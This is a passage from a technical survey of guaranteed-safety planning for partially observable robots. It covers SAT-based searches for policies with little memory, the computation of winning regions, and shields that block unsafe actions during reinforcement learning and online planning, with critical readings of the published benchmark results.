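Raising the threshold for the guaranteed payoff can reduce the expected payoff, sometimes abruptly. In RockSample, the average payoff stayed at about 15.7 for thresholds from 0 to 6, but dropped 28% to 11.3 for thresholds above 6.5. In Hallway, it declined steadily from about 7,137 with a threshold of 0 to about 6,161 with a threshold of 5,150, a loss of 14%. For the mining robot, it fell from about 45 to about 36 as soon as the threshold was positive, and to 25 for thresholds above 12.5.

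These results weaken the claim that guarantees are impractical, but only for models with few enough reachable supports to list, as in these experiments. The experiments also test thresholds only up to the highest one the agent can guarantee, which in some models is no better than what it would get by doing nothing.

### When certainty is too much to ask

In the tiger problem, it is exactly that. Both doors stay in the support however long the agent listens, so the only policy that is safe with probability 1 is to listen forever, paying for every sound and never collecting the reward. Suppose the agent has heard the tiger on the left 20 more times than on the right. The risk in opening the right-hand door is then

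$$\frac{0.15^{20}}{0.85^{20}+0.15^{20}} \approx 9 \times 10^{-16}.$$

The probability-one criterion forbids this just as it forbids opening a door at the start, when the risk is 1/2. Few people would want a machine to follow this rule, so Ho and colleagues' worry about excessive caution is reasonable here.

The criterion also cannot rank policies when no safe policy exists. The corridor robot whose wheels may spin will eventually fall into a pit under every policy, but some policies keep it out for much longer than others. To prefer those policies, a designer needs a measure that takes probabilities into account.

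Another objection is that the model itself may be wrong. If the designer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it omits a fatal transition, reducing the risk inside the model from $10^{-15}$ to 0 is negligible by comparison, and the effort might be better spent on checking the model.

These are good reasons not to demand certainty about every hazard. They are weaker reasons to use expected reward, because the policies researchers compute seldom have risks as small as $10^{-15}$. The best policy for the tiger problem has a 3% risk each time it opens a door. The mining robot has a 10% risk of catastrophe, although it could avoid catastrophe entirely by giving up a sixth of its expected payoff. A designer can also require that the agent avoid, with probability 1, the hazards that some useful policy can rule out, and set a chance constraint on the rest.

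## Policies with little memory, found by SAT solvers

In the worst case, a policy that rules out a hazard with probability 1 needs exponentially many memory states, as in the process with ten loops, but many models need far fewer. The robot that alternates left and right in the corridor, for example, only has to remember which way it went last.

Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, search directly for such policies. They fix the number of memory states and write a propositional formula that can be made true only if a policy with that much memory exists. They then run a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values of the variables that make the formula true. This can take exponential time, but modern solvers are fast on many very large formulas.

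### What a bound on memory changes

A policy with $\mu$ memory states consists of two tables. One lists the actions the agent may take in each memory state, and the other lists the memory states it may move to after each action and observation. The agent picks at random among the listed options. The exact probabilities don't affect whether it reaches a goal with probability 1, so the tables don't need to record them.

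Such a policy is short and easy to check. Pairing each state $s$ of the model with each memory state $m$ gives at most $|S|\mu$ pairs, some of which can arise under the policy. The policy reaches the goal with probability 1 exactly when every pair that can arise has a path to the goal that the policy allows. If one of these pairs has no such path, the agent may reach that pair and then never reach the goal, and if they all have one, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 for the same reason as in the exact algorithm. An ordinary graph search can check this condition, so the problem is in NP, whereas without the bound on memory it is EXPTIME-complete.

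Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the problem is also NP-hard, even for memoryless agents, which react only to the latest observation. Asadi and colleagues give an explicit reduction from satisfiability. The first step takes the agent to the first literal of a randomly picked clause. The agent sees which variable the literal contains, but not whether it is negated, and answers "true" or "false". If the answer makes the literal true, the agent reaches the goal. Otherwise it moves on to the next literal, and if all three answers fail, it falls into a trap. A memoryless agent has to give the same answer for a variable in every clause, so its answers define an assignment. It is certain to avoid the trap only if that assignment satisfies every clause.

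### The formula

The formula has four groups of variables:

- $A_{m,a}$ is true if the agent may take action $a$ in memory state $m$.
- $M_{m,z,a,m'}$ is true if the agent's memory may change from $m$ to $m'$ after action $a$ and observation $z$.
- $C_{s,m}$ is true if the agent can end up in state $s$ with memory $m$.
- $P_{s,m,j}$ is true if the policy allows a path of at most $j$ steps from there to the goal.

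The first two groups describe the policy. Simple clauses require at least one action for each memory state and at least one next memory state for each case. The clause $C_{s_0,m_0}$ marks the starting point, and further clauses spread the mark to everything that can follow:

$$C_{s,m} \land A_{m,a} \land M_{m,z,a,m'} \rightarrow C_{s',m'},$$

for every $s'$ that action $a$ can lead to from $s$, where $z$ is the observation in $s'$. The requirement that the goal stays within reach is then

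$$C_{s,m} \rightarrow P_{s,m,k},$$

where $k$ is a limit on the length of paths. Finally, $P_{s,m,j}$ has to be true exactly when some allowed action and memory update can lead to a pair $(s',m')$ for which $P_{s',m',j-1}$ is true. At $j=0$ it is true only in the goal. (The clauses printed by Chatterjee and colleagues omit the "only", without which a solver could declare every state a goal. Junges and colleagues include it in their version.)

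If the agent can never leave the forbidden states, they have no path to the goal, so the formula already rules out any policy that might enter one. These states therefore need no separate clauses.

A pure safety objective has no goal, but we can add one. Suppose that on every move from cells 1, 2 and 3 of the corridor, a helper lifts the robot out with probability $\tfrac{1}{10}$, and that being lifted out is the goal. A robot that never risks falling into a pit is eventually lifted out with probability 1. A policy that could lead the robot into a pit without the helper still does so with positive probability, because the helper may not come in time.

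Suppose this robot starts in cell 2 without a sensor. With one memory state, the formula has no solution. The robot must be allowed to go left, right, or both. If it may go left, then $C$ is true for cell 2, hence for cell 1, and hence for the pit at 0, which has no path to the goal. Going right leads to the other pit in the same way. With two memory states, the formula has a solution. The robot goes left in the first state and switches to the second, then goes right and switches back. It is only ever in cell 2 with the first memory state or in cell 1 with the second, and the helper may come on the next move from either, so $k=1$ is enough.

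A path never needs more than $|S|\mu$ steps, and if $k$ is set to this bound, the number of clauses grows with the cube of the number of states. It grows with the fourth power in a more obvious encoding that has a variable for each position along each path. A solution for any $k$ gives a correct policy, so in practice one starts with a small $k$ and raises it only if the solver finds no solution.

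### Hallways, pursuers and rocks

Chatterjee and colleagues compared the SAT solver Minisat with an explicit solver, which lists the belief supports, on three problems. In their version of Hallway, a robot moves unreliably and sees only the walls around it. In Escape, a robot must forever avoid capture by a randomly moving agent, which it sees only when the agent is on an adjacent cell. In their version of RockSample, a rover must collect two good samples and is destroyed if it samples a bad rock.

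| Benchmark | States | Memory states | SAT solver | Explicit solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 11 × 8 | 3,573 | 2 | 0.6 s | 129 s |
| Hallway, 11 × 9 | 4,189 | 2 | 0.9 s | over 30 min |
| Hallway, 29 × 20 | 39,273 | 2 | 1,157 s | over 30 min |
| Escape, 9 × 9 | 6,564 | 5 | 60 s | 689 s |
| Escape, 12 × 12 | 20,739 | 5 | 505 s | over 30 min |
| RockSample, 9 rocks | 25,173 | 2 | 79 s | 197 s |

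The gap is very large in Hallway and modest in the largest RockSample model. Minisat never used more than 5.6 GB of memory, while the explicit solver had used about 30 GB when it timed out. But Minisat failed to find a policy within half an hour for a Hallway model with 47,581 states.

The running times make the SAT approach look somewhat faster than it would be in practice. They exclude the time needed to generate the formula. Chatterjee and colleagues did this with a small Python program, which they say could be made much faster. They also chose $k$ by inspecting each Hallway model, and for RockSample they set both $k$ and the number of memory states to values they knew were sufficient. A user with an unfamiliar model would have to try several combinations of these two values.

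The memory counts also need care, because in this encoding the action depends only on the memory state, and an observation can influence it only by changing the memory. The corridor robot with a beeping sensor, which goes right after a beep and left after silence, therefore needs two memory states, although it has nothing to remember. So when the solver rules out one memory state for Hallway, it rules out only policies that use the same mix of actions everywhere. Chatterjee and colleagues' conclusion that no memoryless policy exists for Hallway doesn't follow from this result.

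### Growing a winning region

A single policy from a single starting point is enough for a robot that will simply follow it. For a shield, which leaves the agent free to choose among safe actions, a designer needs a large winning region. Junges and colleagues build one by running the search for simple policies over and over:

1. Search for a memoryless policy that meets the reach-avoid objective from some support outside the current region.
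2. Add the supports that this policy covers.
3. Give the agent a new action, a shortcut, that stands for "follow this policy from now on". It leads straight to the goal from the states that the policy covers, and to a forbidden state from all others.
4. Repeat until the solver finds nothing new.

Their example is a small maze. A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, runs along the top, and a two-cell dead end leads down from its left end, middle and right end. The upper cells of the dead ends are 6, 7 and 8, and the lower cells are 9, 10 and 11. The goal is cell 10, at the bottom of the middle dead end, and cells 9 and 11 are forbidden. The agent sees only which neighbouring cells are open, so cells 6, 7 and 8 look the same.

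From cell 1 or 5, a memoryless policy works. The agent goes inwards from either end, south from cell 3 and south again from cell 7. Cells 2 and 4 also look the same, and the agent should go right in one and left in the other, but it can toss a coin there and will reach the middle eventually. (The coin replaces a memory of which end the agent came from.)

No memoryless policy works from cell 6 or 8, because the agent would have to go north there and south in cell 7, where it gets the same observation. With the shortcut, the solver can let the agent go north in the second round and then switch to the first policy in cell 1 or 5. The combined policy can treat the same observation differently before and after the switch, so the chain of shortcuts acts as memory, and nobody has to choose its size in advance.

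All the states that one policy covers can go into the region together. If the policy wins from each of two states with the same observation, it also wins when the agent doesn't know which of them it is in. The policy must be the same for both states. In the corridor without a sensor, $\{1\}$ and $\{3\}$ are each winning but need different moves, so $\{1,3\}$ is not winning.

Junges and colleagues also remove the path limit $k$. They give each state a real number, its rank, and require every state the agent can reach to have an allowed action that may lead to a state of lower rank. Ranks can't fall forever in a finite model, so following them down must lead to the goal. The formula no longer grows with the length of the paths, but it now contains inequalities between real numbers, so they solve it with z3, which handles these as well as propositional logic.

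### What the iteration can miss

Every region that the method produces along the way is sound, meaning that the agent has a policy that meets the objective from each support in the region. A designer can therefore stop the method at any time and use the current region. This is not true of the exact algorithm, because if it is stopped early, the remaining supports may include some that it would later have deleted.

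The method is incomplete, however, and may stop before it has found the whole winning region, as it does in the corridor with the helper. Cells 1, 2 and 3 look the same, and every memoryless policy eventually risks a pit from each of them. Junges and colleagues also let the agent take one action and then follow a shortcut, but after one move the robot may still be in the corridor, where no shortcut exists yet. The first round therefore finds nothing and the method stops, although five supports are winning. Shortcuts extend the region backwards from supports already in it. Here each winning support depends on another that has not been found yet, so the solver would have to find the alternation between left and right all at once.

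Adding memory to the model solves the problem. The larger model has $m$ copies of every state, each labeled with a memory value that the agent can see, and the agent chooses the next value along with its action. A memoryless policy in this model is a policy with $m$ memory states in the original. With two copies of the corridor, the solver can find the policy "left on the first value, right on the second". This policy wins from cell 2 or 3 with the first value and from cell 1 or 2 with the second, so it covers all five supports.

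With enough copies, the method finds every winning support. However, the number needed can be exponential, which brings back the computation the method was meant to avoid. Even four bits of memory turn a model with 13,021 states into one with about 208,000.

### How much of the region it found

Junges and colleagues tested the method on twelve models of robots in grids, using a laptop with a limit of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. They compared it with a model checker that computes the whole winning region from the graph of supports. The model checker stored the supports as decision diagrams, a compressed form that can sometimes represent very large sets in little space.

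In the selection below, "share" is the region found as a percentage of all supports, winning or not.

| Model | States | Supports | Share | SAT-based method | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, small | 331 | $3.5 \times 10^{5}$ | about 100% | 19 s | 400 s |
| Rocks, large | 816 | $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ | about 100% | 753 s | out of time |
| Refuel, small | 270 | $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 0.02% | 6 s | 219 s |
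| Avoid, large | 13,021 | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | about 100% | 745 s | out of time |
| Intercept, narrow view | 4,705 | $6.4 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.0001% | 116 s | out of time |
| Obstacle, small | 37 | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | 4% | 2 s | 6 s |
| Obstacle, large | 65 | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.1% | 30 s | out of memory |

The method can find a low share of supports and still miss little, because most supports may be losing. In the small Refuel model, where a rover has to cross a grid without running out of energy, the 0.02% was the entire winning region. Junges and colleagues report that the regions matched the maximal ones on their benchmarks, but the model checker could confirm this only on the three of twelve models where it finished. For Intercept, these experiments don't show whether the remaining 99.9999% contains winning supports.

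The comparison also omits the plain exact algorithm run only on the reachable supports, which may be far fewer than the number in the table. The results show that decision diagrams did not curb the exponential growth on these models, but they don't show how well explicitly listing the reachable supports would have worked.

Finding one policy for the starting belief was often much quicker than finding the whole region. For the large Avoid model, in which a robot keeps its distance from patrols, it took 40 seconds instead of 745, but the region found was about four million times smaller. Junges and colleagues also ran their own version of the earlier fixed-memory search on this narrower task. It solved four of the twelve models with two memory states and $k=30$ throughout, and eleven with the best settings for each model, which were found by hand beforehand. With those settings, it was about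 twice as fast as the new method on the larger of two models in which a robot evades a pursuer.

The policies found with those best settings needed little memory, and the size of a model is a poor guide to how much its policies need. In this version an agent can react to its latest observation without using memory, and a single memory state was enough for the large Avoid model, which has $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ supports. The small Obstacle model has 37 states but needed six memory states, because its robot sees only whether it has reached a trap or the exit.

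### Getting arbitrarily close with little memory

Limit-sure reachability means that the agent can bring its chance of success arbitrarily close to 1. Whether this holds is undecidable, even for policies with finite memory. Asadi and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-complete if the designer fixes the number of memory states or lets it grow only polynomially with the size of the model.

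In the wait-and-commit example, the agent does not need to count its waits. If it commits at each step with a small probability $c$, and each wait moves it on with probability $\tfrac12$, it fails with probability

$$\frac{c}{c + \tfrac12(1-c)} = \frac{2c}{1+c},$$

which is about 0.2% for $c = 0.001$ and tends to 0 with $c$. At $c = 0$, however, the agent waits forever and never reaches the goal. No single policy can therefore serve as proof of the limit-sure property, and the proof has to be a whole family of policies, one for each small $\varepsilon$.

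Asadi and colleagues show that a simple kind of policy family is always enough. Each action the policy uses has a whole-number rank $r$, and the agent takes that action with probability proportional to $\varepsilon^r$. Here waiting has rank 0 and committing has rank 1. The ranks take only polynomially many bits to write down, and a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether the resulting policies approach certainty as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the problem is in NP.

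A bound on memory can change the answer, though. In the example with a left and a right room and $x = 0.6$, an agent that counts its waits can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. An agent that commits at random without counting wins with probability at most 0.6, and with any fixed number of memory states the winning probability stays bounded away from 1. The model is therefore limit-sure in general but not for any fixed memory size.

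So far the result is only a theorem. Asadi and colleagues ran no experiments and leave the translation into SAT to future work.

### When no small policy turns up

A graph search can verify any policy that a SAT solver finds. A failed search rules out only policies with the number of memory states tried, so it doesn't prove that the task is impossible. In the Escape models, the solver established that four memory states were not enough, but a policy with five existed.

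Even showing that no policy of a given size exists requires a large enough $k$. The theorem by Chatterjee and colleagues guarantees that $k$ is large enough when $k \geq |S|\mu$, which is 3,573 for the smallest Hallway model with one memory state. They used $k = 14$, based on the diameter of the graph, but did not give the calculation. A policy that rules out some actions can make the shortest path to the goal longer than the diameter, so a small $k$ needs a separate justification. A search that runs out of time does not show whether a policy exists, of the given size or any other.

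Proving that no safe policy exists would require ruling out every memory size up to the number of supports, and the exact algorithm is a better tool for that. If the model has too many reachable supports for the exact algorithm too, the designer cannot tell whether the robot needs a better sensor or only a policy with more memory.

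## Shields that block unsafe actions during learning and planning

A shield is a filter that uses a computed winning region to restrict the choices of any other program that controls the robot, even one that is still learning. With a shield, the designer does not have to pick one safe policy from the region.

### One step behind a shield

Let $W$ be a winning region in which every support has an action that keeps the agent inside, like the one that the deletion algorithm computes for safety. From support $B$, the shield permits the actions

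$$\nu(B) = \{\, a \in A : B_{a,z} \in W \text{ for every observation } z \text{ that is possible after } a \,\}.$$

Each step of a run then goes as follows:

1. For each action, the shield works out every support that could come next, one for each possible observation.
2. It removes the action if any of those supports lies outside $W$.
3. The learner or planner picks one of the remaining actions, by whatever method it uses.
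4. The agent carries out the action and receives an observation, and the shield updates the support.

In the corridor with reliable moves and no sensor, the shield blocks the move left when the robot could be in either cell 1 or cell 2, so the robot can only go right. If cell 2 is the only possible position, the shield allows both moves and the learner chooses between them.

The exponential computation is done before the robot starts. During a run, the shield only updates one set of states and looks up the results in $W$. Junges and colleagues store the region as a list of its largest supports, so the shield looks up a support by checking whether any set on the list contains it.

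An agent that starts inside $W$ and takes only permitted actions is safe however it chooses among them, by the same proof that the deletion algorithm is sound. The guarantee therefore covers a learner that picks actions at random (as many do at the start of training), one that changes its policy after every step, and one with a bug that makes it prefer the worst action available. It holds from the first training episode, provided that the model is correct and the shield's code has no bugs.

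Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot guarantee safety during learning, because the agent improves its policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives. An agent that starts with no knowledge of pits has to fall into some before it learns to avoid them.

A filter on single steps is enough here because the permitted risk is zero at every step. If the designer allowed a 1% risk over the whole run, whether an action was acceptable would depend on how much risk the agent took at other times. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that shields for such a limit cannot keep the strong guarantees that ordinary shields give on both safety and freedom of choice.

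For a reach-avoid objective, the shield keeps the agent in a region from which it can still reach the goal with probability 1, so it also blocks moves into harmless dead ends. But it cannot make the agent approach the goal. Junges and colleagues prove that a shielded agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if its policy is fair, meaning that it keeps trying every permitted action in any situation that keeps recurring. A learner that explores at random is fair, but one that settles into moving back and forth between two cells may never reach the goal, although it stays safe.

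### What the designer has to know in advance

To compute a shield, the designer needs the starting support, the forbidden states, the transitions that are possible and the observations that each state can produce. As explained earlier, the probabilities and rewards can remain unknown, and for safety alone the model may contain extra transitions. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove both points for shields. (The sentence that introduces their theorem on extra transitions has the condition the wrong way round, but the formal definition is right.)

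The same shield can therefore remain valid after many changes. If the model already includes wheel slips, the shield stays valid when worn tyres make slips more common, or when the designer changes the rewards to give the robot a new task. But a new kind of fault or a new forbidden state requires a new shield.

This is still a lot to know, since much of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that it can work without a model. But an agent seems to need some such knowledge to be safe from the first episode.

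### Learning with and without a shield

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six of the grid models that Junges and colleagues had used: Obstacle, Refuel, Avoid, Rocks, Evade and Intercept. In Evade, a robot heads for an exit while a faster robot pursues it, and in Intercept the agent is the pursuer. The models had 37 to 5,976 states, and computing the shields took 2 to 167 seconds.

The shields were combined with five learning algorithms based on neural networks: DQN, DDQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE. The shield is a mask that removes the blocked actions from the network's options at each step. The table shows how many of 5,000 REINFORCE episodes contained a safety violation, averaged over the six models.

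| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent violated safety in 63% of episodes while learning and still did so in about 20% afterwards. The shielded agent had no violations, which follows from the theorem, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements the theorem correctly.

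In the last two rows, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. In one, it was then switched off, and almost half of the remaining 4,000 episodes had violations because the agent had never had to learn what the shield was preventing. In the other, the probability of applying the shield at each step fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the agent encountered the occasional penalty and learned to imitate the shield. This version had five violations in 5,000 episodes, which may be good enough where a forbidden state is merely a nuisance, but it no longer provides a probability-one guarantee.

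A shield tracks the support and blocks actions, and Carr and colleagues tested whether tracking alone would be enough to keep a learner safe. Giving unshielded learners the support as an extra input helped them learn faster but did not make them safe. In one Obstacle run, a DQN agent could have been in either of two groups of cells. It estimated the value of going south at 784 and of going west, the next best move, at 733. It went south, then south again, and hit a trap. When the support contained only the second group of cells, the same network put the value of south at −456. Going south when both groups were possible was consistent with maximising expected reward, because a likely gain can outweigh a possible crash.

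A shielded agent that received only the observation did far better than an unshielded agent that received the observation, the support and the list of permitted actions. The unshielded agent had the list but still had to learn from crashes to follow it.

### Effects on reward and learning speed

Shielded agents also mostly learned faster, because they wasted fewer episodes. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it can't crash and reaches the goal after about 47 steps. The shielded learner therefore receives the reward for success early and often, while the unshielded one receives mostly penalties. In Avoid, the unshielded learner settled in a corner that the patrols never visit and earned an average reward of −100, compared with 991 for the best policy.

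Rewarding the agent for getting closer to the goal is a common remedy when rewards are rare. In these experiments it sped up early learning but could reduce the final reward, apparently because it encouraged unshielded agents to take risks. When Carr and colleagues let the agent see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six models, even without a shield. So the tasks were hard because the agent lacked information, and a shield supplies part of that information.

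The gains varied. In Evade, rewards improved only marginally because the shield rarely blocks anything and the collisions it prevents were unlikely anyway. A random policy reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. The theorem guarantees that a fair agent eventually reaches the exit, but sets no limit on the number of steps. DQN and DDQN had trouble finding the best policy even with shields.

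In Refuel, a shield can lower the reward if episodes are short. An unshielded rover often reaches the goal in under 13 steps by taking the risk that its moves won't carry it far enough before its energy runs out. The shield makes the rover turn back and recharge, and the rover may need several attempts to reach the goal. The disadvantage shrinks with longer episodes because the rover has time to try again.

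The comparison probably overstates how much shields improve rewards. Carr and colleagues used mostly default settings, and their REINFORCE network has no memory of its own, which is a serious handicap when the state is hidden. A stronger learner might close some of the gap in reward, but without a shield it would still have no guarantee of safety.

### Shields inside a planner

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds shields to POMCP, a planner that simulates possible futures from a sample of states before each move. In the paper's example, a robot on a six-by-six grid moves one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. After one move east from the top left corner, the robot may be in the second or third cell of the top row, and the fifth cell holds an obstacle. In one run with plain POMCP, the robot moved east again and hit the obstacle.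 A shield blocks that second move because the robot might be in the third cell and move two cells to the fifth.

The shield can be applied at two points in planning. With prior pruning, it removes unsafe actions once, before the simulations begin. The simulations themselves remain unrestricted, so POMCP may choose an action because it leads to a shortcut that the shield will later block. With on-the-fly backtracking, the shield also checks every action inside the simulations and cuts off branches that leave the winning region, so the planner's estimates are based on moves the robot will be able to make. In a Refuel model with 470 states, the average return was −262 with prior pruning and 905 with backtracking.

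Sheng and colleagues ran each method ten times on nine models. The robot never entered an unsafe state with any form of shield, but without one it did so in every model, averaging between 0.5 and 192 times per run. Shields added at most about half a second per decision, and sometimes saved time by removing branches. In one Refuel model, prior pruning cut the time per decision from 0.84 to 0.14 seconds.

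Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that these results fall short of a probability-one guarantee. Their shield checks the planner's sample of states instead of the exact support, so it can miss unlikely states, which POMCP tends to drop from the sample.

Such omissions always make the shield more permissive, because every nonempty subset of a winning support is also winning. Suppose the corridor robot may be in cell 1 or 2, but the sample has lost cell 1. The shield then checks only $\{2\}$ and permits a move left, which is fatal from cell 1. Sheng and colleagues suggest using enough samples, but no fixed number of samples rules out the error in every model. G-POMCP, the planner for guaranteed payoffs, avoids the error by computing the support separately with set operations, which would also work here.

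### Why division helps

Computing the winning region remains the bottleneck. Computing a single shield for the whole model did not finish within an hour on three of Sheng and colleagues' nine models, the smallest of which had 1,081 states. Dividing a model into parts can help a great deal, because the number of supports grows exponentially with the number of states.

Suppose two robots work in separate buildings, each with its own controls and sensors, and each building has ten states. Each robot has $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ possible supports, so a designer who treats the buildings separately has 2,046 supports to examine. A designer who treats them as one system has to examine pairs of supports, and there are

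$$1{,}023^2 = 1{,}046{,}529$$

of these. With five buildings, the comparison is between 5,115 supports and about $10^{15}$ combinations. The designer loses nothing by dividing the system, because neither robot's safety depends on where the other is or what it does.

Splitting a single map saves about as much. A map of 20 cells has 1,048,575 supports, while each half of ten cells has 1,023. But a robot can cross from one half to the other, so the halves are not independent.

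### When the parts interact

Using a separate shield for each part of a system can fail when the same action must be safe for several parts. Suppose two robots, each in its own five-cell corridor, follow the same radio command, and their positions are always visible. Each robot's wheels sometimes spin, independently of the other's. Either robot alone could stay safe forever by turning back before each pit, so two separate shields would mark cells 1 to 3 as safe.

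No policy keeps both robots safe. If both are in cell 2 and the command is "left", one may move to cell 1 while the other stays in cell 2. The next command must then be "right" to keep the first robot out of the pit. If that robot's wheels spin while the other moves, they end up in cells 1 and 3, where any command sends one of them into a pit. The same problem arises in reverse if the first command is "right". A joint shield would show the designer in advance that the task is impossible, while the separate shields would reveal this only when they had no allowed command left in common.

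When each robot has its own controls, splitting a joint shield into a separate list of allowed actions for each robot can permit unsafe combinations. For example, two robots may meet at a narrow doorway, where either can go through if the other waits. The joint shield permits "first goes, second waits" and "first waits, second goes". The separate lists allow each robot to "go or wait", so both can go and collide. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem as a loss of coordination information.

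One solution is to let each agent rely on a guarantee from another. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses a platoon of cars as its motivating example. The shield for one car can assume, for instance, that the car ahead stays within certain limits, which that car's shield must guarantee. This works if the guarantees form a chain, but if two cars' guarantees each depend on the other, neither is established. The 2026 work on contracts instead keeps one safety requirement for the whole group and searches for individual obligations that together imply it.

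Obligations strict enough to work without coordination may leave agents few actions to choose from. In the experiments of *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the more conservative of two settings restricted movement so much that trained agents did only slightly better than random ones.

### One shield per room

Sheng and colleagues' factored shielding method divides a map into rooms. The model of each room contains the room's cells and the outside cells that the robot can reach from them in one move. In the six-by-six example, the model of the first room has nine cells inside the room and four outside it, which gives 8,191 possible supports, compared with about 69 billion for the whole 36-cell map.

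The method first computes the winning region of the room that contains the goal. It then computes regions for the neighbouring rooms, counting outside cells in the first region as goals, and continues from room to room until nothing changes. The union of the regions is a winning region for the whole map. The proof requires the outside cells that count as goals to be winning together as one support, because supports that are winning separately may not be winning when combined. In the corridor, $\{1\}$ and $\{3\}$ were each winning, but $\{1,3\}$ was not.

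A factored region can miss winning positions, which makes the shield overly cautious but not unsafe. In one of Sheng and colleagues' examples, the robot stands just inside the second room, where obstacles make it unsafe to go on. It could step back into the first room and try again until a slide carried it two cells forward, past the bad position, and this eventually succeeds with probability 1. But the position is winning only if the first room has a safe way back, and the first room has one only if the position is winning. Because the method works on one room at a time, it accepts neither and misses a plan that crosses the doorway repeatedly.

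The table gives average returns with on-the-fly backtracking. Returns are close to 1,000 when the robot reaches the goal quickly.

| Model | States | No shield | Single shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 82 | 974 | 962 | 964 |
| Refuel, 9 × 9 | 470 | 742 | 905 | 761 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | −199 | out of time | 934 |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 4,157 | 1,001 | 1,021 | 1,062 |
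| Rocks, 8 × 8 | 37,000 | 1,013 | out of time | 1,092 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1,008 | out of time | 540 |

Factored shields finished on every model, including the one with 1.2 million states. Their returns were usually close to those of the single shield, but were noticeably lower in the 9 × 9 Refuel model. In the largest Rocks model, shielding reduced the return by almost half. The unshielded planner visited unsafe states only 1.9 times per run there, and each bad rock carried a penalty of just 20 points, so it could still earn a high return without being safe. In the larger Refuel model, the shield improved both safety and return, probably because the unshielded robot tended to run out of energy early and then sat idle.

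### Conditions for combining shields

Carr and colleagues' 2025 work on compositional shields gives a more general method for learning agents. The designer can divide a model by location or by feature, for example by separating fuel from collisions. For Evade and Intercept, they divided the grid into quadrants and made 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's. Each part again includes the states that the agent can enter in one step from inside it. In that part's model, the agent stays in such a boundary state forever, because another part covers what happens next.

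The combined shield permits an action only if the shields of all the parts permit it. Carr and colleagues prove that it keeps the agent out of the forbidden states under these conditions:

- Every state of the full model belongs to at least one part.
- Every possible starting state in a part is also a starting state in that part's own model.
- A forbidden state counts as forbidden in every part where it appears, including on the boundary.
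- The supports that the parts track add up to the support of the full model.

The proof proceeds one step at a time. For every state the agent may be in, some part contains that state and all its successors. That part's shield blocks any action that could lead from that state to a forbidden one, and an action is removed if any shield blocks it.

Carr and colleagues say that the last condition holds by construction, but a tracker confined to one part would lose track of a robot that left that part and came back, because the part's model has no way out of a boundary state. The simplest remedy is to track the support on the full model, which they also allow, and give each shield the portion that falls in its part. Tracking one support takes little computation, even when listing them all is infeasible.

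More seriously, the theorem does not rule out a shield that blocks every action. This can happen to the corridor robot that has no sensor and whose wheels sometimes spin, if cells 0, 1 and 2 form one part and cells 3 and 4 the other. Each part has a shield that always permits some action, because leaving the part counts as safe. The robot starts in cell 2 and moves right, so it may now be in cell 2 or 3. The second shield permits only a move left, after which the robot may be in cell 1, 2 or 3. The first shield then permits only a move right and the second only a move left, so the robot has to move but has no permitted action. The theorem still holds, because no permitted action leads into a pit. Sheng and colleagues' method guards against this by accepting an exit only if it leads into the next room's winning region.

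### How far the compositional method scales

Carr and colleagues computed shields for four kinds of model, both whole and in parts, with a time limit of about 28 hours.

| Model | States | Time, whole | States in a part | Time, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | out of time | 145 | 1,605 s |
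| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | out of time | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | out of time | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Dividing a model into parts made no difference or added a second on the smallest Obstacle and Refuel models, and was about seven to eleven times faster on some of the larger ones. Carr and colleagues also solved models in parts that they could not solve whole. They describe these as two orders of magnitude larger, but the state counts differ by less than that. The largest model they solved whole has 10,368 states. Of the models they solved in parts and whose full size they report, the largest has 49,235, less than five times as many. The 16 × 16 version of Evade was too large even to build whole. If its 16 parts have 14,501 states each and do not overlap, it has about 232,000 states, or 22 times as many as the largest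 model solved whole.

In the learning experiments, agents with combined shields had no violations. They reached the goal in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for a single shield and 25% without one. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs and the unshielded agent in 40%. (The violation counts for the unshielded agent are the same 3,153 and 1,023 as in the earlier experiments on six models, so they probably come from there.)

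Dividing the map into separate parts also lets the agent start practice episodes in any of them, instead of always at the original starting point. On the larger models, this reduced the training needed from about 3,500 to about 2,000 episodes.

Carr and colleagues chose all the divisions by hand, using the symmetry of the grids. They suggest that software could look for groups of states with few transitions between them, since fewer crossings mean fewer conflicts between shields. A warehouse with narrow doors would divide well, but an open floor where the robot may be almost anywhere would not, because the belief support would keep spreading over several parts at once.

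## Models in which little is hidden

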